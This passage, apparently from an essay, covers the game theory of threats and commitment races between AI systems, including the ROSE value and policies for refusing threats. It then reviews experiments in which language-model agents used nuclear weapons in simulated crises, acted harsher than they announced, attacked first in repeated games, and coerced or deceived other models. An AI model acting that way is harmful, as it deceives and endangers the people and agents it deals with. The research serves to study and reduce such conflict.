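*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), which gives *x* = 47.

Together, the systems asked for 2 points too many and lost 6, but they avoided a disaster. Without the extra half-point, a system could demand 70 per cent at no risk, because it would get 70 if its rival wanted only 30 and would otherwise still get the 49 that a modest demand would have brought.

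Under the same rule, two systems that each demanded 60 would get 20 each, instead of nothing as in the earlier game. But a milder clash also strengthens the incentive to commit. Committing to 60 is now the better choice as long as the rival's chance of committing is below 1/3, up from 0.2. In the equilibrium where neither can see the other's choice, clashes rise from 4 to 11 per cent of meetings, and the average payoff falls from 48 to 46.7. Graded punishments limit the damage from an honest mistake, but they don't necessarily make agents better off once the agents adjust to them.

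On 13 April, the day after publishing the post, its author put the chance that the solution worked at 75 per cent, because a system might accidentally imagine its rival accurately while deciding what to commit to. By 16 April the author had found a potentially fatal flaw.

The solution relies on each system refusing to yield to extreme demands. But suppose a system meets a rival that bound itself to an extreme demand before it could have known how anyone would respond. A policy of refusing couldn't have deterred that rival, so refusing only leads to a fight. The system would do better to add an exception to its policy and yield to such rivals. The exception doesn't seem to encourage more of them, since by definition they committed without knowing about it. But if every system adds the exception, those that bind themselves early and in ignorance get what they demand, and the race to commit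 first resumes.

A commenter argued that refusal can still work because it punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding. If agents often hid that they had made themselves unyielding on purpose, others would learn to suspect every unyielding agent and refuse them all. The post's author came to think this might be right, since even a simple system may be able to predict the simpler parts of a more complex system's reasoning. The author still hoped that graded punishments would keep small overlaps from turning into disasters, but was less certain that commitment races would end fairly.

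## Bargaining rules that do not reward threats

An agent that commits to a fair share needs a rule for deciding what is fair. The two rules that brought systems A and B into conflict over computing power both measure each side's gain from the disagreement point. This is reasonable if nobody can change that point. But a player who can make disagreement worse for the other side can use the same rules to claim a bigger share.

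### How the power to hurt raises a share

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his bargaining solution to players who can threaten each other. Each player first chooses a threat, which he must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats set the disagreement point from which the players bargain. If they can pay each other, Nash's solution evenly splits the gain from agreeing, so each player picks the threat that would leave him furthest ahead of the other if the talks failed.

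Under this rule, Alice could get far more from her threat than the 1,000 dollars she asked for. If she presses the button, she has 9,500 dollars and Bob has nothing. If they agree, they have 20,000 between them, a gain of 10,500. Splitting that gain equally leaves Alice with 14,750 dollars and Bob with 5,250. In general, if carrying out a threat would cost the victim *h* and the threatener *c*, the threat is worth (*h* − *c*)/2 to the threatener.

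Nash's choice was deliberate. In an earlier paper, also called *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) had derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) strengthened the basis for the threat-based version by following up Nash's suggestion about how to choose among its equilibria. They also found that enforcing the threats, an awkward assumption in a single encounter, is much less of a problem when the players interact repeatedly and can sign contracts.

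Adam and Ehud Kalai's *CoCo* (cooperative-competitive) *value* gives the same answer for two players who can pay each other. The players produce the largest possible total and split it evenly. Then they work out who would finish ahead, and by how much, if each tried only to beat the other. The player who would finish behind pays the other player half of that difference.

Suppose Bob alone decides what happens, and Alice can only pay him. One option gives Alice nothing and Bob 41 dollars, and the other gives Alice 40 and Bob 20. The larger total is 60, and Bob can finish at most 41 ahead. The rule gives him half the total plus half that lead, which is 30 + 20.5 = 50.5 dollars, and Alice gets 9.5. Bob then finds a way to cost Alice 1,000 dollars at no cost to himself. He could now finish 1,041 ahead, so he gets 550.5 dollars and Alice gets −490.5. Bob never carries out the threat, but Alice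 would have been better off if he had ignored her and taken his 41 dollars, leaving her with zero.

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that this rule encourages everyone to invent nastier weapons to be paid for not using them. Suppose each of two players can spend 100 dollars on a device that would cost the other 1,000. If only one builds it, the builder gains 400 after paying for the device and the other loses 500. If both build it, the threats cancel out and each loses the 100 dollars spent. Each player does better by building whatever the other does, so the rule creates a prisoner's dilemma.

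The CoCo value follows from a list of axioms, so a different result requires giving one up. Diffractor would give up the axiom that extra options never lower a player's payoff. That axiom fails in Chicken, where a driver whose car never had a steering wheel gets his way because everyone else swerves. If he gains a wheel, the others will expect him to swerve sometimes. The CoCo proof starts from a player who can only hurt the other, and assumes he would get at least as much after gaining harmless options. But Alice might pay someone who couldn't help hurting her and still refuse to pay someone who could just stop.

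A natural fix is to bargain from what each player would actually do if the talks failed. Bob would take his 41 dollars. An even split of the remaining gain again gives him 50.5 dollars, and the weapon doesn't raise his share because he gains nothing by using it and so wouldn't. But if he enjoyed using it even as much as gaining one extra cent, he would use it, and his share would jump to about 550 dollars. A commenter on Diffractor's post noted that agents could also change their own preferences before bargaining to give themselves a more frightening fallback. Diffractor wanted a rule under which a one-cent change in a player's payoffs couldn't change the outcome by hundreds of dollars.

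### Paying Bob only what he could get for himself

In 2022 Diffractor proposed the *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction, on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems safe. When Bob alone acts and Alice can pay him, the formula is simple:

- Bob gets max *B*.
- Alice gets max (*A* + *B*) − max *B*.

*A* and *B* are Alice's and Bob's payoffs before any payment, and each maximum is taken over all of Bob's options. Bob could get 41 dollars by choosing what is best for himself, so Alice pays him 21 dollars to choose the option that brings him 20 and her 40. (She adds a cent so that he strictly prefers the deal.) The weapon changes neither maximum, so it doesn't increase what he gets.

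| | CoCo: Alice, Bob | ROSE: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has his two original options | 9.5, 50.5 | 19, 41 |
| Bob can also cost Alice 1,000 for free | −490.5, 550.5 | 19, 41 |

Diffractor proved that no other division meets all of these conditions in the simple case:

- Each player gets at least what he or she can guarantee without the other's help.
- The players reach the largest possible total.
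- An option that only duplicates what Bob can already do makes no difference.
- Bob never loses by gaining options.
- A free means of destroying payoffs makes no difference.

The condition about gaining options is the axiom that Diffractor rejects in general. It is easier to accept here because Alice can respond only by paying.

The proof starts from a different game, in which Bob chooses between 19 for Alice with 41 for himself, and 40 for Alice with 20 for himself. Alice is sure of at least 19, Bob can guarantee himself 41, and the total can't exceed 60, so they must get exactly 19 and 41. The next step lets Bob destroy Alice's money at no cost to himself, which by assumption changes nothing. He can now leave her with 0 while keeping 41, so adding the original game's selfish option, which has the same result, gives him nothing new. The last step removes both his ability to destroy her money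 and the option that gave them 19 and 41, which leaves him with the two options he had in the original game. Bob can't gain from losing options, but he can still guarantee himself 41, so Alice gets the other 19.

This rule can leave a seller with almost no profit. One reader imagined a baker who has already made a loaf and can only give it to Alice or throw it away. Neither choice benefits him, so under the rule Alice owes him only a cent. If he phoned her before baking and asked her to cover the ingredients, his profit would still be a cent. Sellers do better if a sale requires both sides to agree on a price. An object worth 5 dollars to its owner and 13 to the buyer then sells for 9, as it would under most other rules.

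### Taking turns at going first

If both players can act, each would like to commit first. Diffractor's method calculates the outcome for each order and averages the results. The player who goes first picks a strategy and gives the other just enough to secure its cooperation. The other can then propose a better plan that guarantees the first player the same payoff, and keep the rest of what they can produce together.

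Suppose the players in the earlier table's game of Chicken can pay each other. If Alice goes first and threatens, Bob's best reply is to refrain, which gives her 5 and him nothing. But they would produce a total of 8 if both refrained, so Bob guarantees her 5 of the 8 and keeps 3. If Bob goes first, he gets 5 and she gets 3. Averaging the two orders gives each player 4. As long as both accept this result, neither has a reason to race to go first, because the two orders are only steps in the calculation.

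In general, let *T* be the largest total they can produce, and let *S*ᴀ and *S*ʙ be the most that Alice and Bob can each extract by going first. Alice gets *T*/2 + (*S*ᴀ − *S*ʙ)/2, and Bob gets the rest. In the game with Bob's two options, *T* is 60, *S*ᴀ is 19 and *S*ʙ is 41, so Alice again gets 19.

The formula also gives no reward for simple destruction. Suppose Alice goes first and can cost Bob 1,000 dollars whatever he does next. Doing so lowers both the total and the most Bob could get for himself by 1,000 dollars. Alice can extract only the difference between the two, which stays the same.

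For larger groups, Diffractor first tried treating the game as a set of contests between two teams. This failed in an example about a shared house with a bomb in it. The bomb counts as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, unless someone gives it a dollar. The team method gave the bomb a payoff only slightly above −1, so nobody would pay it enough and the house would blow up. Averaging over every order in which the individual players could go solves the problem, because every player, including the bomb, then gets at least what it could guarantee alone.

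### Threats that still pay

The ROSE value still rewards threats to hurt the other player only if he makes a choice the threatener doesn't want. Suppose Bob can choose between two options. The first gives Alice 10 and Bob 50, and the second gives Alice 20 and Bob 10. The ROSE value gives Alice 10 and Bob 50. Alice then invents a device that reduces Bob's payoff from the first option by 50, to 0, but leaves the second unchanged.

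If Alice goes first and switches the device on, Bob can get at most 10. Her preferred option still produces 30 in total, so she can extract 20, up from 10. Averaging this with the case in which Bob goes first gives her 15 and him 45. If the device cost him 5,000 dollars instead of 50, she would still get only 15. The CoCo value also gives Alice 10 without the device, but even the 50-dollar device raises that to 35.

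Diffractor concedes that such threats are still rewarded, but in proportion to what the threatener can gain from them rather than how much they hurt. In a later comment, Diffractor described a possible replacement that avoided the problem but still needed a lot of work. Diffractor also had no argument that self-interested agents would adopt the ROSE value.

### Refusing just often enough

Even with a formula for fair division, Alice has to decide what to do when Bob ignores it. If she accepts any offer better than nothing, he will offer her next to nothing. But if she rejects every unfair offer, an honest disagreement over one dollar can leave them both with nothing. Yudkowsky proposes that she refuse unfair offers just often enough that Bob can't expect to gain by making them.

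Suppose Bob proposes how to divide 10 dollars with Alice, and both get nothing if she refuses. Alice thinks 5 each is fair, but Bob proposes to keep 6. She should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Bob then averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars, so he would have done better by proposing an even split.

| Bob keeps | Alice accepts just under | Bob's average | Alice's average |
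|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | just under 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | just under 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | just under 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | just under 5 | 0.56 |

The rule comes from *planecrash*, a serial novel that Yudkowsky co-wrote. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends it for all threats and commitments. One reader had independently thought of an alternative rule, in which Alice accepts with a probability equal to the share she is offered. Bob would still do best by proposing an even split, but this rule wastes much more than Yudkowsky's because Alice would turn down half of all fair offers.

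Samin applies the rule to a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, and if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an average of 2 each. If Bob has committed to going straight, Alice should swerve 97 per cent of the time. Bob then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than he would have averaged with the coin toss. Alice averages about −4, much better than the −100 she would get by never swerving.

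The rule is gentle here only because Bob would lose so much in a crash. It is harsh when the person making the threat would lose little by carrying it out. Alice wants 1,000 dollars and would lose only 500 by pressing her button, so Bob must pay less than one time in three to make her threat unprofitable. Being known for this policy helps Bob by discouraging threats, but if Alice has already wired the button to fire unless he pays, following the policy means he will lose his 10,000 dollars more than two times in three.

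Samin advises refusing a threat outright if one knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. A commenter added that this shouldn't extend to a bank that will repossess a house if its owner stops paying. The bank would be acting in its own interest, like the firm in Schelling's example that promises to match a price cut, and a homeowner who ignored the bank on principle would lose the house.

Repeated offers are a further difficulty. Suppose Bob first proposes to keep 9 dollars, then proposes an even split if Alice refuses. She accepts the first offer about 5/9 of the time, so he averages 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9, or about 7.2 dollars. Samin suggests that she always reject first offers from people who do this, explain her policy, and make clear that she will consider only one more. But Bob might have a legitimate reason to improve his offer, such as learning that the goods are worth more than he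 thought. A commenter saw no strategy that would let Alice consider such offers without letting Bob exploit her, and Samin didn't provide one.

### When two agents disagree about what is fair

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) addresses honest disagreement about fairness without using randomization. Two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always cheat. If one program insists on cheating in a single round, it gets 14 and the other gets 9. The other program would do better with 9 than with 8, but if it were known to accept 9, its opponent would never offer it 12.

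Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. Suppose Alice thinks 12 each is fair, while Bob thinks 11 for her and 13 for him is fair. Alice can accept a deal that gives her 10 and him 11, because he gets less than the 12 she would have agreed to, so asking for more gained him nothing. Bob can accept it too, because she gets less than the 11 he thought she deserved. Both get less than they would under either split, but more than the 8 each would get if both cheated throughout.

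To find such a deal, each side lists possible outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later entry is worse for both sides and less fair to the one that wrote the list. Unless one side has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two lists should meet at an outcome between their starting points. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalised the idea by giving each player its own set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

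In the discussion, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the *other* player considers fair for it. Alice would get 11 and Bob 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But Bob's opinion would then affect only Alice's share, so a spiteful Bob could claim that she deserved much less without losing anything himself. Yudkowsky's version penalizes the player who makes such a claim, as the extra half-point did in the scheme of graded punishments for superintelligent systems. One commenter concluded that agents who trust each other need only a tiny penalty and can get very close to Armstrong's result.

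These methods would have helped systems A and B, which demanded 66.7 and 50 of the same 100 units of computing power.

| | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse to compromise | 0 | 0 |
| B accepts A's demand just under 3/4 of the time | just under 50 | 25 |
| Each gets what the other considers fair for it | 50 | 33.3 |

B loses more from random refusal because it destroys B's share along with A's. Armstrong's method wastes only the 16.7 units in dispute, but it works only if they can leave part of the resource unused. The ROSE value is constructed similarly but wastes nothing. In the Chicken example, the player who goes first leaves the other with 3. If each limits the other to 3, they get 3 each, and splitting the remaining 2 evenly brings them both to 4.

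In *planecrash*, children who play the dividing game long enough converge on a shared idea of fairness, and refusals become rare. A commenter on Samin's post asked whether adults bargaining for high stakes should also adjust their ideas of fairness after frequent refusals. Adjusting lets a stubborn opponent train them to accept less, but if they don't adjust and the matter is complicated enough for ideas of fairness to differ widely, they may destroy nearly as much value as agents who never compromise. Samin would allow children to adjust, but not adults dealing with strangers, and certainly not towards a lopsided standard.

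### Whether refusing threats removes them

Samin expects capable agents to threaten each other rarely, because an agent that knows the rule can see that a threat will bring it less than a fair offer would. It also shouldn't matter who committed first, because Alice responds to Bob's demand for 60 per cent in the same way no matter when he committed to it. If everyone knew that everyone else followed this policy, nobody would have a reason to enter a commitment race.

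A commenter objected that any sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder, so agents have a reason to make themselves as unresponsive as boulders. Samin replied that swerving doesn't bring more real boulders, because they don't roll into the road in response to what drivers do. An agent that makes itself as unresponsive as a boulder to get others to swerve is making a threat, and others should refuse to swerve. This distinction is sound if Alice can tell such an agent from a real boulder. The same commenter asked whether anyone could derive these results from a formal decision theory, and another remembered Yudkowsky calling that an open problem.

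DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that a policy of fair demands and measured refusals prevents conflict only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if the other side chooses its own policy as a best response to it. He doubts both conditions. Alice avoids adjusting her policy to Bob's so that he can't exploit her, and Bob may avoid adjusting to hers for the same reason. In reply to Samin, DiGiovanni accepts that it is irrational to threaten someone *known* to follow the policy. But Bob may have committed himself to the threat earlier, when he expected Alice to follow a different policy.

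Suppose Bob must commit to demanding either 50 or 60 of 100 points before he knows whom he will meet. A demand for 50 always succeeds. Some people always give in to a demand for 60, and the rest accept it with the probability in the left-hand column.

| Probability that a refuser accepts | Refuser's average against a demand for 60 | Share who always give in above which demanding 60 pays |
|---|---|---|
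| 83% | 33.2 | 2% |
| 80% | 32 | 17% |
| 75% | 30 | 33% |
| 50% | 20 | 67% |
| 0% | 0 | 83% |

If Alice accepts a demand for 60 with a probability of 83 per cent, just below 5/6, Bob does only slightly worse by making it than by making a fair demand. If he thinks that even one person in fifty is a pushover who will always accept, he should demand 60. Refusing more often deters him better, but Alice loses more if he has committed anyway. Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion of his 2013 post that the penalty must be steep enough to outweigh the temptation from a few exploitable agents. How steep that is depends on how common Bob believes such agents are, and Alice may have no way to influence that belief.

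Bob could avoid a clash by looking up Alice's commitment before making his own, but DiGiovanni explains that he might not look because Alice's program may demand more from anyone who does. People who look first are probably planning to adapt to whatever they find. Bob could instead commit blindly to a program that lowers its demand if it clashes with hers, but Alice could write her program to exploit that too. If Bob would rather risk a conflict than be exploited in either of these ways, he will commit blindly and hold firm.

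Alice also can't assume that Bob will be fair just because both of them reason well. Two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently, or rely on different evidence about each other. A commenter on Samin's post described the problem as symmetrical, because the target wants a fixed policy that discourages threats and the threatener wants one that makes targets give in. Targets might break the symmetry by cooperating with one another, but the commenter thought other factors could favour threateners.

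The procedure with two lists has a related weakness. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, bargaining with one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down in an ordinary confrontation. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that a disagreement can no longer end in disaster and may demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would need proof of what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is hard to provide. Safe Pareto improvements don't require a shared idea of fairness, but they too must deal with the temptation to demand more.

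DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are safer than greedy ones because a wider range of agents will accept them, so an agent that is unsure whom it will meet has some reason to make modest demands. But he disputes that a good policy for refusing threats is enough to prevent such conflict. Such a policy removes the incentive to threaten an agent when it is known in advance, which is a strong reason to make it public early.

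## How language-model agents make and answer threats

A language model is a program trained to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. It becomes an agent when someone treats its output as actions, such as moves in a game or messages to another program. Kokotajlo's self-modifying AI systems were hypothetical, but researchers have since put real models into conflict with each other and recorded their threats, actions and stated reasons.

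A model may make a threat because its instructions or the rules of the game reward threats, because the texts it learned from contain many threats, or because it expects the other agent to attack. Mutual threats can be self-fulfilling only if each agent makes them because it expects an attack, and most of the experiments don't separate this cause from the others.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each player predicted the other's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The players had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither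 saw the other's choice before making its own.

In 95 per cent of the games, both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. One or both sides used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of games, and one or both threatened the other's cities, or went further, in 76 per cent.

Payne counted 285 threats in which a player explicitly stated what would happen if the opponent did a certain thing. The opponent chose a milder action on the next turn after 27 per cent of them, and otherwise continued as before or escalated. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, so the figure mostly describes how opponents responded to that model. Using nuclear weapons worked no better, as the opponent eased off in only four of the 28 cases where Payne could observe the response. To know whether the threats had any effect, we would also need to know how often players eased off when nobody had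 threatened them.

Models sometimes eased off, but they never chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit conditional threats | 34 | 241 | 10 |
| Actions close to what the model announced | 72% | 75% | 50% |
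| Actions clearly harsher than announced | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Predictions close to the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average error in predicting aggression | slightly too high | too low | too high |

The models wrote a good deal about each other's intentions. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 was systematically bluffing, after GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would skip steps when escalating if this was to its advantage. This was accurate, since Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels of conflict but went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its moves around the nuclear threshold.

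Claude sometimes described the trap of mutual fear precisely. In one game it wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it chose to de-escalate. In another, against a copy of itself, it recognised that the two were in a dangerous spiral but ordered several nuclear strikes. It explained that if it backed down, every rival would learn that pressure worked. Reassurance from the opponent would not have removed this concern about reputation.

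GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it used them in every match and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave it a preference for restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could override. But the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the deadlines may not have caused the whole change.

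The totals also include moves that no model chose. To imitate accidents, Payne's software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. The online critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* reports that this happened 46 times and that the totals include the resulting actions as the models' behaviour. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents of this kind, and Gemini ordered the third deliberately.

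The main predecessor to Payne's study was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which five older models ran simulated countries. All five escalated, some suddenly, and the countries tended to fall into arms races. The models justified some of their actions by citing deterrence or the advantages of striking first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found much the same in 12 newer models. Since then, models have become far more capable, and Payne's design lets us compare what a model predicted with what it did. Researchers have also begun to debate whether the escalation comes from the models.

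### Rules that reward escalation

In Payne's games, the player who chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a big enough lead won the game. Players gained nothing by keeping the peace. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until a player had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The models received only descriptions of their options, without the numbers behind them, but they could track changes in territory from turn to turn.

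One side's gain was the other's loss, so unless the contest ended in all-out nuclear war, there was no peaceful outcome that both sides would have preferred to it. The games therefore don't fit the definition of a mutually coercive equilibrium, whatever the players believed about each other. Payne's briefings also discouraged compromise. In one scenario, he told both leaders that their allies would desert them if they backed down.

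*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame with a different outcome. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, wrote their own moves and set their own aims. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after League and Dawson gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

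This suggests that the goal mattered more than the weapons, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also let players write their own moves, and League and Dawson can't tell how much that contributed to the restraint in the first two versions.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson saw clear imitation in a different set of games, about the Napoleonic Wars, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. But repeating history can't explain Payne's results, because the real Cold War crises ended without anyone using a nuclear weapon. If the models were imitating anything, it was more likely what strategists wrote about nuclear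 war than what governments did.

The rules and the training texts can't fully explain how the models make threats. In the scenario about deserting allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a warning that they were considering nuclear weapons. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario under the same rules, the conflict reached threats against cities within 16 turns. All three models presumably learned from similar texts, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them afterwards.

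In the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, another language model determined the consequences of each country's actions. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that a model in this role can itself escalate a conflict, because what it writes determines the situation the players respond to.

### Copies that attack each other

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game, which leaves less room for these complications. Copies of the same model chose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked, and the players didn't know how many rounds there would be. From best to worst, the outcomes for each player were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

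One round of this game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the prospect of further rounds can turn it into an assurance game. Chupilkin gave the models only the order of the outcomes, so suppose they are worth 5, 4, 1 and 0, and each peaceful round has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another. Two players who never attack then earn an average of 10 each. A player who attacks in the first round earns 5 against a peaceful opponent or 1 against another attacker. If the opponent stays peaceful with probability *p*, restraint earns an average of 10*p* and attacking earns 1 + 4*p*, so restraint is better if *p* is above 1/6.

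Chupilkin ran 20 games with each model in each of four versions. In one version there were three players, in another the players knew there would be exactly ten rounds, and in a third they could send public messages. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack.

| | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
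| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

When the models knew which round was the last, three-quarters of the games ended in the first round. Even Claude, which had never attacked in the basic game, attacked in every game with a known end. Several models wrote out the same backward reasoning that makes the thermostat prisoners turn their dials down when they know which round is the last.

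Adding a third player makes restraint riskier without changing what anyone wants. With the numbers above, a player should hold back only if there is more than a 1/6 chance that *both* opponents will be peaceful. If the opponents decide independently, each must be at least 41 per cent likely to hold back. We would expect players who respond to this risk to attack more often, as they did.

But many attackers in the basic game did not reason about risk this way. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is true however unlikely the other player is to attack. In other games it argued that attacking was the better choice whatever the opponent did. A player who believes this will attack even when it is certain the other player won't, so it is treating the game as a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance could help only a player who took the later rounds into account.

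Chupilkin classed 28 per cent of the private explanations in the basic game as precautionary and 51 per cent as attempts to maintain cooperation. These shares don't show how many attackers expected an attack, because peaceful games supplied more explanations: 20 for a peaceful ten-round game, but only two for a first-round attack. Chupilkin acknowledges that a model's explanation may also differ from what produced its choice.

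Messages appear to have reduced attacks from 65 to 42.5 per cent of games, but most of the reduction came before anyone had read a message. According to Chupilkin, players could read each other's messages only from the next round on. Almost all the attacks came in the first round, and first-round attacks fell from 51 to 33 out of 80 games. Perhaps the models expected a more cooperative opponent once they knew they could talk, or the mention of messages made them write more cooperatively. Human players in Khan's experiment, by contrast, exchanged messages before they chose.

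Messages may still have helped keep the peace after that. GPT-5 proposed that each side give one round's notice before attacking, which would have removed the fear of surprise, but nothing bound the players to keep such a promise.

### Changing what a model expects

To test whether expectations drive threats, an experimenter would keep the rules and goals fixed and change only what a model believes about its opponent. Payne's first-strike scenario only partly does this. He told each player that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack and might launch it within hours. But he also told them that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation, and he set a deadline of 15 turns.

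The models reacted differently to this briefing. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn, arguing that GPT-5.2 was using repeated final warnings as cover for its own preparations. Claude wrote that its intelligence reports had significant gaps and that acting on them could start the war it was trying to prevent. It began by pulling its forces back to where they had been before the crisis. Gemini, its opponent in that game, responded by de-escalating, but Claude later built up the pressure again and won.

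In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) ran a larger experiment in which eight models played the governments and organisations involved in the dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. They varied the briefing but kept the conflict the same. Across 3,604 games, all eight models escalated more when the briefing presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the briefing stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation fell back to near its original level.

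This fits the idea that expecting coercion produces more of it. But the briefing framed the whole scenario, so it could both suggest coercion to the model playing the United States and lead the others to expect it. To separate these effects, Adl and Williams would have to warn only the targets and see whether they became more aggressive towards an American player that had received no such hint.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a link between belief and action by examining what a model writes about its opponent as they play repeated games. One of the opponents played tit-for-tat, so the model could earn more in the long run by cooperating. When the model correctly identified this strategy, it learned to cooperate. In almost half of the rounds, it misidentified the strategy and leaned towards defection.

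If the model defects because it mistakenly judges tit-for-tat to be hostile, tit-for-tat defects in the next round, which seems to confirm the judgment. The experiment shows that the model's beliefs and choices are correlated, but not that the beliefs came first, since a model already inclined to defect might also describe its opponent less accurately.

Models may also fail to act on what they believe. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude probably took its restraint for weakness, but kept showing restraint. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) attributes poor play more generally to mismatches between what models observe, believe and do. If so, accurate information that an opponent is peaceful won't always make a model peaceful.

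*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses a repeated stag hunt in which agents may receive false information about each other's choices. It compares their behaviour with a belief threshold like the one for the two villages. Seeing less cooperation can lower an agent's estimate of the chance that the other will hunt stag, until hunting hare becomes the better choice. The paper cautions that a model might follow this pattern without representing any such probability. This may not matter much for predicting a trap, because two agents that give up on cooperation whenever they see too little of it can get stuck hunting hare whether or not they actually hold beliefs.

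The personality an experimenter assigns to a model can also affect whether it cooperates. In *NetworkGames* (2025), models with different personality types played a stag hunt with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice if the partner is more than 1/3 likely to cooperate. The models cooperated 53 per cent of the time on average. Against a partner who cooperated at that rate, cooperating would have earned about 2.6 a round and defecting about 2.1, so many of the models defected more than an accurate view of the average partner would justify. Models with a "feeling" personality cooperated significantly more than those with a "thinking" one, although both faced the same payoffs.

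Results from one model may not hold for another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies and generations had become similar in competitive games but still differed in how much they cooperated. An agent that has learned what to expect from one model could therefore badly misjudge another.

### Agents acting for people

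Personal agents now buy things and make arrangements for their users, so they may increasingly deal with agents whose users want something different. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that models instructed to coerce other models could sometimes change the other models' decisions, but less reliably than models instructed to deceive them. That experiment, the simulated crises and the simple games all show what models do in situations researchers set up. None of these studies documents mutual coercion between agents in ordinary use.

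The experiments do suggest where to look for it. A user who tells an agent to settle a dispute on the user's terms gives it much the same goal that League and Dawson gave Red. Unless they have reputations to lose, two agents that meet for a single purchase also have no later rounds to protect, as in Chupilkin's games with a known end. Instructions can also shape how an agent responds to threats. The prompts in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) include rules for which threats to give in to and which to ignore. Users or companies that can learn an agent's rules can also work out which threats are worth making.

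## Surrogate goals and other ways to make carried-out threats less harmful

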